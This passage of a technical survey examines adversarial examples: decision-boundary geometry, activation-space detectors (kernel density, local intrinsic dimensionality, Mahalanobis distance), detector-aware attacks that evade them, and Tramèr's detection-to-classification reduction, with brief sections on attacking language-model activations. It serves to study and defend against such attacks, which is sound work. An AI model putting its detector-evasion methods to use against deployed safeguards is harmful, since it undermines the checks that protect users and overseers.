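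A test on photographs is harder to interpret. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. As resolution rose, estimates of k hardly changed and the networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. But the same L-infinity budget allows five times the L2 length at 320 pixels as at 64, so the linear argument predicts this increase too. At 320 pixels, n is 307,200 and the highest estimate of k is 31, so n and n − k differ by only 0.01%. Changing only the resolution of such photographs therefore cannot show whether the gap, n − k, or the ambient dimension, n, is responsible.

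Separating them requires changing k while n stays fixed. Haldar and colleagues did this in a second set of simulations, with n = 2,000, and networks became more robust as k rose. The gap theory predicts this, but the clusters also moved farther apart as k rose. Their centres were random points, and the typical distance between such points grows as √k, so raising k from 100 to 400 would double it. The greater distance alone would mean that an attacker needed a larger perturbation.

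### How many directions lead to an error?

Each of these theories has implications for how many directions lead from an image to a nearby decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, repeating this until they had 50 directions. They also sampled random combinations of these directions and measured the distance to the boundary along each.

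The boundary stayed close throughout these subspaces, and the distance to it grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. The table gives accuracy for perturbations along only the first or only the tenth direction.

| L2 length | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Robust, first | Robust, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
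| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

For the ordinary network, even the tenth direction led to an error within a distance of 0.5 for every image. Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away and made it flatter. Architecture mattered less, although the two tested, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, belong to the same broad family.

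The search stopped at 50 directions, so the true number could be much higher. The number probably varies by dataset, since on MNIST the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images.

These measurements count against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. They also show that a purely linear explanation is incomplete. If a ten-class network's scores were exactly linear around an image, the image's class would have only nine boundaries with the other classes. Once the search had found the nine corresponding directions, any direction perpendicular to all of them would run parallel to every boundary and never reach one. Finding 50 nearby errors therefore requires curved boundaries, which agrees with the finding that networks are less linear in attack directions than in random ones.

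The result fits both the off-manifold view, which allows for thousands of dangerous normal directions, and the view that class regions extend in nearly all dimensions and surround each image. Paiton and colleagues didn't measure how much of each direction ran along the manifold. If k is 26, at most 26 of the 50 perpendicular directions can be tangent to the manifold, so at least 48% of their combined squared length must be normal to it. If k is 128, as in Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder, all 50 could in principle be tangent.

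An attacker's control over a network can also depend on how many dimensions the attacker can change. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) altered the vectors that represent the first tokens (words or parts of words) of a language model's input, to make the model produce a chosen sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to the number of dimensions altered. In Pythia-1.4B, which uses 2,048 dimensions per token, changing one input token's vector controlled about 120 output tokens, and changing only a fraction of the dimensions reduced this number in proportion. Across eight models, controlling one output token took between 15 and 48 dimensions. Fort put no limit on the size of the changes, so this law describes how much output an attacker can control, not the distance to the nearest error.

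### Which predictions have had a separate test?

Only ambient dimension has been tested repeatedly with the data held fixed. Adding constant coordinates, adding grey borders and copying pixels all made ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable, as both the linear argument and the off-manifold view predict. Concentration of measure on the manifold can't explain this, because none of these changes brings errors on the manifold closer to other points relative to the scale of the data. Strong enough adversarial training removed the effect on enlarged images, so it isn't inevitable.

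The evidence on intrinsic dimension with n held fixed is much weaker. Networks were more robust at higher k in Haldar and colleagues' simulations, but less robust on CIFAR-10, which has the higher k, than on enlarged MNIST images. The distance between classes also changed in the first comparison, and many other properties of the images changed in the second, so we can't tell from either which prediction is right.

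Gilmer and colleagues' experiment on spheres holds the gap between n and k fixed, because the codimension of a sphere is always 1. Their attack found errors on the spheres in 500 dimensions, and they could train the ReLU network so that the attack found none only up to about 60 dimensions. A network can therefore have errors near typical points without a large gap. But n and k rose together in that experiment, and under the sphere bound the effect comes from k. Placing spheres of different dimensions, with the same two radii, in a space of fixed dimension would separate the effects of n and k.

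## Do hidden states leave the region of normal activations?

A network's layers amplify some directions of the input and discard others, so an image off the data manifold doesn't necessarily have hidden states off the activation manifold. The earlier classifier computes x + 10y, with clean data at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attack moves the first point to (0.98, −0.2). If a network computes the whole sum in a single hidden unit, its clean hidden states are 1 and −1, and the attacked one is −1.02, almost the same as for a clean input of the other class. If a second network has one hidden unit for x and another for 10y, and adds them only at the output, its attacked hidden state is (0.98, −2), which is about 2 away from the nearest clean one. Both networks give the same answer to every input, but the attack produces an unusual hidden state only in the second.

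A classifier usually computes its class scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so an attack succeeds only if it moves the last hidden state across the boundary to another class. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't move it across. Attacks and noise should therefore look different deep in the network, even though they move inputs similar distances off the data manifold. This doesn't establish whether the hidden state is still in the region of normal activations after it crosses the boundary.

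### Three places to end up

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and distinguished three cases:

- The example is far from the natural examples of the wrong class, even though the network assigns it to that class.
- It is close to the wrong class and well past the boundary.
- It is close to the boundary, with both classes nearby.

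Measuring an example's distance from the wrong class can detect examples far from that class, but may miss those near the decision boundary. To detect these, Feinman and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty by running each input through it 50 times, switching off a random set of hidden units each time, and recording how much the output varied. Neither method works well when an example is close to the wrong class and far from the boundary.

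### Four scores

Let h be the hidden state of the input being tested, and let h₁, …, h_N be the hidden states of clean reference inputs. Let r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances from h to its k nearest reference states. Most detectors that use distance in activation space rely on one of four scores.

**Kernel density** measures how crowded the area around h is:

(1/N) Σ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²/σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a reference state's contribution fades with distance. Feinman and colleagues use only reference states from the class the network predicts. A low density suggests an attack, whereas for the other three scores a high value does.

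**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average (r₁ + … + r_k)/k.

**Local intrinsic dimensionality** is the quantity ℓ from the work on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which is high when a point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The usual estimate is:

−[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹

**Mahalanobis distance** takes into account how much the clean states vary in each direction:

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

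Here μ is the mean of the clean states and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides the displacement along each one by its standard deviation, so a short move in a direction where clean states hardly vary counts as a large distance.

Suppose four clean states lie almost on a horizontal line, at (−2, 0.1), (−1, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and (2, 0.1). Their variance is 2.5 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. With σ = 1 and k = 4, the scores for three test states are as follows.

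| Test state | Kernel density | Nearest-neighbour distance | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), amid the clean states | 0.19 | 1.50 | 2.9 | 0 |
| (0, 1), above the line | 0.06 | 1.84 | 5.1 | 10 |
| (3, 0), past the end of the line | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Four states are far too few to estimate dimension well, but the example shows how much the scores can disagree. Nearest-neighbour distance ranks the state past the end of the line as the most unusual. The other three scores rank the state above the line as the most unusual, and the difference between the two states is greatest for the Mahalanobis distance. A detector's success or failure is therefore evidence about one kind of displacement, not about distance from the manifold in general.

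### The early detectors

Feinman and colleagues measured density in the last hidden layer. They followed a few MNIST images through an iterated attack and found that the density under the correct class fell at each step while the density under the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed at about the point where the network's prediction changed.

They also compared attacks with random noise of about the same size. For CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a lower density than its noisy counterpart in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack. If attacks and noise affected the hidden state equally, the figure would be about 50%. The off-manifold view therefore has better support in activation space than in input space.

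Two versions of the iterated attack show the difference between density and uncertainty. The first stopped as soon as the network made an error. On CIFAR-10, it raised the network's uncertainty for 83% of images and lowered the density for 76%. The second ran for a fixed number of steps, continuing well past the decision boundary. It raised uncertainty for only 4% of images but lowered density for 99%. The hidden states had moved away from the boundary without ending up among the wrong class's natural states.

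Detection studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial input a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Feinman and colleagues combined density and uncertainty estimates and reached 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, counting noisy images as clean.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that density does not always distinguish adversarial examples from normal points. Their illustration shows a normal point and an adversarial one with the same density and nearest-neighbour distance, but the local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.53 at the normal point and 4.36 at the adversarial one. An adversarial example close to several class manifolds should have neighbours from more than one of them, and together these neighbours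 spread in more directions than a single manifold does.

Their detector computed the score at every layer, using 100 clean images as the reference, and combined the scores with logistic regression trained on known attacks. The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98.9% against the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a very small successful perturbation, compared with 93.8% for density and uncertainty together. In the CIFAR-10 network, attacks became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end, and most clearly in the final layer of class probabilities. Noisy images scored about the same as clean ones there.

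One would expect this if an attack has to change the last layers. But the final layer's output is the network's classification, so an unusual score there may just mean that the network gives several classes similar probabilities. The detector would then be measuring closeness to the decision boundary more than distance from the manifold.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, using a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all classes. Like Ma and colleagues, they combined scores from several layers. The table gives AUCs for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is another attack that looks for a small perturbation.

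| Score | One-step attack | Iterated attack | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and output confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

The advantage of the Mahalanobis distance suggests that attacks shift hidden states in directions where those of clean inputs hardly vary. But detection scores depend heavily on the set-up. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, local intrinsic dimensionality scored 98.9% in the experiments of Ma and colleagues and 82.2% here, with the same dataset but a different network. The best layer also varies. With the Mahalanobis distance, Lee and colleagues often found earlier layers more useful than the last one, for example against DeepFool.

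The detectors in the table had also been trained on the attack they were tested on. When Lee and colleagues trained them only on the one-step attack, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 93.9% against the Carlini and Wagner attack but fell to 78.1% against DeepFool. The density detector's AUC against the iterated attack was 16.2%, which means it usually scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

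### Attack confidence

The Carlini and Wagner attack has a setting, κ, that controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed every other class's score. At κ = 0 the attack can stop at the decision boundary, and at higher values it has to go past it. Ma and colleagues used κ = 0. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at higher values, training a new detector for each κ on examples the attack produced at that value.

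| κ | AUC | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40% |

This supports the suspicion that much of the original success came from examples lying close to the boundary. As κ rises, examples may move from the boundary towards the wrong class, the case Feinman and colleagues considered hardest to detect. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure where the hidden states went, and confidence isn't the only factor in detection. The detector of Ma and colleagues had an AUC of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 against the iterated attack that continues well past the boundary. That attack doesn't minimize the perturbation, so it may push hidden states past the natural examples of the wrong class.

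Training on all five values of κ at once lowered the detector's AUC at κ = 0 from 99.1% to 84.2%, and the detector detected less than 45% of attacks at every setting. This may be because low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial examples differ from clean images in opposite ways at some layers, which would prevent logistic regression from separating both from clean images with one flat boundary.

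Lu and colleagues also tested an attack that limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Even at κ = 0, a detector trained on one version of this attack caught only 43% of examples on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at κ = 40, images made with the attack on a different network fooled the target about 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of them.

Ma and colleagues added the detector's score to the attack's objective. The attack then failed on at least 95.7% of images, and they concluded that knowing about the score didn't help the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients* later fooled the same detector with high-confidence examples, without optimising the score, so the earlier result showed only that one attack had failed.

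### Changed words

An attacker has less freedom with text than with images. Replacing a word swaps one input vector for another that ordinary text also produces, so only the combination of vectors can be unusual. This doesn't apply to attacks like Fort's, which change the vectors directly.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) nevertheless describes word and character changes as moving text away from the manifold of normal data. Other detectors for text classifiers measure instability instead of distance. *RTD-Guard* (2026) is based on the idea that the prediction for an attacked text is very sensitive to further changes at the substituted words, while the prediction for a clean text is stable. In an example from *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), the text's internal representation is much more sensitive to the adversarial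 word "terrible" than to the original "awful". Both patterns could occur if the adversarial text is close to the decision boundary, even if its hidden state is not far from normal ones.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of adversarial and random token replacements on language models that generate text. They chose random positions in a passage, used the model's gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and kept the replacement that made the passage least probable. In a control passage, they put random tokens at the same positions. In GPT-2, the adversarial replacements disrupted the hidden states more than the random ones did.

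This agrees with the comparison between attacks and noise in image classifiers, but it doesn't show that the hidden states left the normal region. One measure compares whole sets of hidden states before and after the change, so it can fall even if every new state is normal. The other is the change in estimated intrinsic dimension, which ordinary corruption also affects. At higher corruption rates, random tokens raised the estimate while typing errors lowered it in early layers, so it can shift in either direction without an attack. The adversarial replacements also didn't have to preserve the passage's meaning, so they are less constrained than an imperceptible change to an image.

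### Copying another image's hidden state

All of these attacks targeted the network's output and left the hidden states unconstrained. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) instead chose the target hidden state in advance. They searched for a small change to a source image that would bring its hidden state as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, and a person looking at the result sees only the source image.

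In the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the attack removed an average of 88% of the original distance between the hidden states of the source and guide images. It removed only 34% at the second convolutional layer, so small changes to the pixels have much more influence deeper in the network. In a test on 100 image pairs, the network assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to the source's.

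The altered images' hidden states also looked normal. In 71% of cases, the attacked state had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's. Sabour and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution, centred on the guide's state, to the states near it, and found that it described the attacked states well. This test is easy for the attack to pass, because the attacked state was typically much closer to the guide's than the states of natural images of the same class are to one another. But a detector based on distance would miss the attack for the same reason. In a similar test, the hidden states from ordinary attacks on the class label fitted poorly with the natural ones around their nearest neighbour.

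Ordinary attacks often produce unusual hidden states, at least in the networks tested, but an attacker who aims for a normal state can get very close to one. An input can therefore be off the data manifold while its last hidden state is near the activation manifold, as in the network with a single hidden unit.

Sabour and colleagues matched only one layer at a time, and earlier layers still resembled the source, so a detector that compares layers might detect the mismatch. The method was also less reliable on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the low-resolution images of CIFAR-10, where some images needed changes large enough to make traces of the guide visible. The early detectors' best results come from these same datasets, where normal-looking hidden states may be harder to produce.

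None of the main explanations of adversarial examples fully accounts for this attack. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source, the attack removed only about 20% of the distance, which counts against the linear explanation. The attack also worked on untrained networks. It again removed 88% of the distance in the last hidden layer when the random weights were chosen to be mutually perpendicular, and 74% with ordinary random weights. An untrained network has learned no features, so predictive patterns in the data can't be the cause in those networks.

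### Vision-language models

*GeoDetect* applies the four scores to models that process images together with text. It tests two versions of CLIP, which encode images and text separately and compare the results, and two other models, ALBEF and TCL, which also combine the two encodings into a fused representation. The nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and density scores use only the image encoder's output. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses several layers and, in ALBEF and TCL, the fused representation too.

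The clean hidden states of these models vary mostly along a few directions, more so than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The earlier finding that adversarial states have extra energy in rarely used directions comes from the CLIP version built on a ResNet-50. Those adversarial states also had larger residuals when reconstructed from the ten main directions of the clean states. But the clean and adversarial distributions differed most along the leading directions, especially the first 20. The attacks therefore moved hidden states substantially along the directions that clean data use, as well as outside them. A ten-dimensional plane is also a crude approximation of the activation manifold, so a state can be far from the plane without being unusual.

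Detection was often nearly perfect against fixed attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All four scores had AUCs between 96.6% and 100% for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on five image classification datasets. These tests compare attacked inputs with clean ones, while Feinman et al. and Ma et al. also required their detectors to accept noisy images.

The results were much weaker when the attack targeted the fused representation. The table gives AUCs for ALBEF on ImageNet.

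| Score | Attack on the image encoder's output | Attack on the fused representation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 96.8% | 66.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 81.4% |

Nearest-neighbour distance, with an AUC of 51.9%, is hardly better than guessing. To catch 95% of these attacks, it would also flag 94% of clean images. For TCL on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with captions, the AUC was 32.9%, so attacked images usually had closer neighbours than clean ones. A likely reason for the weak detection is that three of the scores examine the image encoder's output, where the attacker only needs to make a change that later layers will amplify. The weakness also depends on the data, since on CIFAR-10 every score detected the same kind of attack on ALBEF with an AUC above 99%.

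### Assumptions behind the theory

*GeoDetect* also offers a theory of why adversarial states should leave the manifold. It assumes that clean and adversarial states are normally distributed and that the attacker maximises the divergence between the two distributions. If d is the displacement of a hidden state, this roughly means maximising dᵀΣ⁻¹d, the square of its Mahalanobis length. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to movement in directions where clean states hardly vary, so the theory assumes much of its conclusion. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer is not trying to maximise this divergence, and the attacker in Sabour and colleagues' experiments does nearly the opposite. The attacks that *GeoDetect* tests fit the assumption better because they target the model's representation directly.

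The derivation also contradicts the paper's description of low-variance components as amplified. Its formula for the best adversarial state multiplies the component in a direction with variance s by λ/(s + λ), where λ is a positive constant. This factor never exceeds 1, so the formula never increases any component. With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 10% of its component and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 99%, so the low-variance components become larger only relative to the others.

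The last step of the argument is that moving a state off the manifold increases its average distance from clean states. This isn't true in general. In the example with four clean states, an attack that moved (3, 0) to (0, 1) would take the state off the line but reduce its average distance to the clean states from 3.00 to 1.84.

### Attackers who know the detector

A detector-aware attack is designed to fool the model while keeping the detector's score normal. *GeoDetect* includes such attacks against detectors that score images by nearest-neighbour distance or local intrinsic dimensionality. The attacker knows the model and the score but uses a different set of clean reference images from the detector's. The table gives AUCs on Flickr30k for attacks on the image encoder's output.

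| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, fixed attack | Detector-aware | Local intrinsic dimensionality, fixed attack | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 99.99% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 100% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

For ALBEF and TCL, detection by nearest-neighbour distance went from nearly perfect to chance. Local intrinsic dimensionality did better than nearest-neighbour distance in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The two exceptions were for the vision-transformer version of CLIP on Flickr30k, and in one of them adversarial images looked more normal than clean ones. On COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, local intrinsic dimensionality had AUCs of 84% to 95%, compared with 68% to 74% for nearest-neighbour distance.

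*GeoDetect* concludes that its method remains robust and reliably distinguishes adversarial from clean inputs across all models. The results don't support this for nearest-neighbour distance, and they support it for local intrinsic dimensionality only on some models. The claim is more reasonable for local intrinsic dimensionality on COCO, but some of those results suggest that the attack was weak. When the attack targeted ALBEF's fused representation on Flickr30k, trying to evade the detector raised the AUC from 74.3% to 89.8%, so an attacker could have done better by ignoring the detector. Part of the increase may come from the smaller reference sets in the detector-aware tests, but it could also mean that the search failed to lower the score, as in the test by Ma and colleagues.

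## What each view implies for detection by distance in activation space

A detector that scores hidden states accepts an input if its score s is at most some threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise. Designers often set τ so that the detector rejects about 5% of clean inputs. To get past both the network and the detector, an attacker who starts from an image x of class y needs an input x′ that meets three conditions:

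- It is within the budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- The network assigns it to a class other than y.
- The detector accepts it: s(x′) ≤ τ.

A detector protects an image x only if x has no accepted errors, meaning inputs within the allowed perturbation of x that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it averages over the inputs that a particular attack found. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a stricter measure called robust accuracy with detection. This measure counts an image only if it has no accepted errors and the system accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. Many early detectors that did well against fixed attacks failed against attackers who knew about them.

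### How much room each explanation leaves

If errors lie only off the manifold, a detector that accepted only points on it would accept no errors. In practice, the estimate of the manifold is too rough for this. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder produced CIFAR-10 reconstructions that were on average 7.88 from the originals, so a detector based on it would need a threshold of about 8 or more to accept most clean images. An attack of typical length, about 0.3, at right angles to the existing reconstruction error would raise a distance of 7.88 only to 7.886.

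A detector in activation space can also miss an adversarial example if the layer it examines does not preserve the displacement, as Sabour and colleagues' attack showed.

Errors on the manifold are at distance zero from it, so no threshold on that distance can separate them from correctly classified inputs. The only remedy with this kind of defence is a network that makes fewer test errors, although a detector that measured closeness to the decision boundary might catch some of them. How much this matters depends on the data. A perfect distance detector could have stopped most attacks on the curves that Kindermans and Staats generated, where on-manifold attacks did little damage. It would have missed many attacks on high-dimensional spheres, where even very rare errors lie close to typical points.

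The feature-based view is also discouraging for detection by distance. If an attack adds small patterns that real images of the wrong class contain, the resulting hidden state may resemble hidden states from that class. The superposition view is slightly more encouraging, since an attack that relies on interference has to activate an unusual combination of features.

If class regions fill most of the input space, the detector may have the same problem, because it is also a classifier, with the classes "accept" and "reject". Its accepted region can be enormous in input space even if it is small in activation space. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and the detector examines a layer with 512 units. Fixing all 512 activations generally leaves 2,560 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting the score.

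*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) provides evidence that accepted regions extend far from natural images. It studies an attack that changes the image greatly while keeping the network's answer the same, the reverse of the usual attack. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector caught all of these inputs at an L2 distance of about 12 from the originals, roughly seven times the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows. When the attack also pulled the hidden state towards those of clean images, it completely evaded both this detector and a second one fitted to different data.

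### An accepted error that ordinary attacks miss

A detector can have an almost perfect AUC against an ordinary attack even when nearly every input has a misclassified input close to it that the detector accepts. Suppose the last hidden state has one coordinate, u, that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and 400 others that contain only random noise in clean states, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Clean states are then about √400 × 0.1 = 2 from the centre of their class. The detector measures the distance to the nearer class centre, and a threshold of 2.12 accepts 95% of clean states.

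The network outputs "cat" if u + 2v is positive, where v is one of the noisy coordinates. It misclassifies a clean cat only if v is below −0.5, more than five standard deviations below the mean, which happens in about one in 3.5 million cases. The table shows how two attacks that change only v affect a typical cat.

| Hidden state | v | Distance to class centre | Network | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
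| Clean | 0 | 2.00 | Cat | Accepts |
| Attack that continues well past the boundary | −1.5 | 2.50 | Dog | Rejects |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | −0.51 | 2.06 | Dog | Accepts |

A test with only the longer attack would give an AUC of nearly 100%. The shorter attack succeeds because the squared distance sums over all 400 noisy coordinates, and a change of 0.51 in one of them adds only 0.26 to a total of 4. If a clean state is close to the threshold, the attacker can offset this increase by slightly reducing the noise in the other coordinates.

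The designer could add a separate test for v, where −0.51 is a clear outlier. But the network might spread the same sensitivity over all 400 coordinates, with a weight of 0.1 on each. The attacker would then move each coordinate by just over 0.025, a quarter of its ordinary scatter, and only a test of that combination of coordinates would reveal the attack.

The off-manifold explanation is true in this example, since the errors have very low density and lie in directions that carry no information about the class. The detector fails because it has to tolerate ordinary noise, which leaves enough room to reach the boundary. In a real network, an attacker would also need a small pixel change that produces the required hidden state.

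### Recent tests against informed attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested detectors for ResNet-18 classifiers against attacks designed to evade each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One detector used a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations. Another, which they call a verifier, was a second network trained to recover the correct class from attacked images. The table gives the AUC and the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted.

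| Dataset | Mahalanobis AUC | Mahalanobis accepted | Verifier AUC | Verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55% | 100% | 79.1% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | 16.2% | 97.0% | 80.8% | 56.9% |
| STL-10 | 11.8% | 99.7% | 79.9% | 51.3% |

An AUC of 0.55% means that attacked images almost always scored as more normal than clean ones. This is much more than they needed to evade detection, which suggests that the accepted region is large and reaches close to most images. A detector that accounted for correlations would fit the clean states more tightly and might do better.

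The verifier's advantage came from adversarial training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 1%. Even with the training, the verifier accepted 95.6% of the successful CIFAR-10 examples from a kind of L2 attack it had not been trained on.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares layers with one another instead of measuring distance in a single layer, which might catch an attack like that of Sabour and colleagues. Most of its AUCs against fixed attacks were above 95%. Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images. The system withstood this attack for only 21% to 23% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly. With an adversarially trained classifier, the figure was about 93%.

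### From detecting attacks to classifying them correctly

Tramèr found a way to judge whether figures like that 93% are plausible. He proved that any detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. The classifier handles an input z in two steps:

1. If the detector accepts z, return the class that the original system gives it.
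2. If the detector rejects z, search every input within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the class of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust for a clean image x at distance ε, meaning that the detector accepts x and rejects every misclassified input within ε of x. If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z, the search for an accepted input within ε/2 of z must succeed, because x is one such input. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the classifier must label it correctly.

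If ε = 8/255 and a pixel's original value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attacker can raise it to 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

The search is far too slow to use, since no known method can reliably search all the inputs around an image in thousands of dimensions. So the theorem doesn't rule out that unlimited computation makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Robust classification therefore seems to be limited by data more than by computation, and the construction uses no more data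 than the detector did.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known. To calculate each paper's robust accuracy, he usually started from 100% and subtracted the network's error rate on clean images, the share of clean images the detector rejected and the share of attacks it missed. The table shows the results for three early detectors that use distances or densities in activation space.

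| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

These figures measure success against fixed attacks. The original papers did not always claim that this success extends to every attack, but anyone relying on such a detector for security would have to assume that it does.

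Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input whose predicted class changes somewhere within ε/2. So in principle, the option to reject inputs at most doubles the perturbation size a defence can withstand. Defences with mathematical guarantees match this closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255.

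The top network on RobustBench today has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so a claim that a detector exceeds about 74% at 16/255 implies a new record. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, and that people label only about 90% correctly. An implied accuracy well above 90% at 8/255 would therefore be suspicious even if classifiers improved greatly.

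The 93% that Yun and colleagues report passes the check. It covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If the network were right on 85% of clean images, the robust accuracy would be 0.85 × 93%, or 79%, less up to 5 points for clean images that the detector rejects. The implied classifier would have at least 74% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would not be a breakthrough. Passing the check doesn't confirm the 93%, because their attack did slightly more damage when it gave more weight to evading the detector, and they tried only three weights.

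Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, claim the first rigorous theory of when detection must succeed. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in the network's embedding space before and after a secret rule rounds every pixel value to a prime number. If the guarantee covered every perturbation within a budget, Tramèr's reduction would yield a classifier with the same guarantee at half that budget, and he notes that his results extend to randomised detectors. One lemma behind the theory puts an upper limit on how spread out an image's neighbours can be, which is higher for attacked images than for clean ones. The actual spread may not be greater, so this lemma alone can't guarantee detection.

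### Projecting inputs back to the manifold

Some defences try to repair inputs instead of rejecting them. MagNet passes each image through an autoencoder, and Defense-GAN replaces it with the closest image that a generator can produce. These defences also test the off-manifold view. If the network makes no errors on the manifold near natural images, it should classify an attacked image correctly after an accurate projection onto the manifold.

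Fawzi and colleagues showed that even an ideal projection is guaranteed to protect only against perturbations up to half as long as the shortest on-manifold attack. For their VGG network on CIFAR-10, that limit would typically be 0.24% of the average image length, which is still about ten times the length of the perturbations that fooled the unprotected network.

Such defences have a poor record. Kindermans and Staats say that defences built on the off-manifold hypothesis, including Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, have had little success, and Kaul and colleagues list MagNet among methods that informed attackers routinely bypass.

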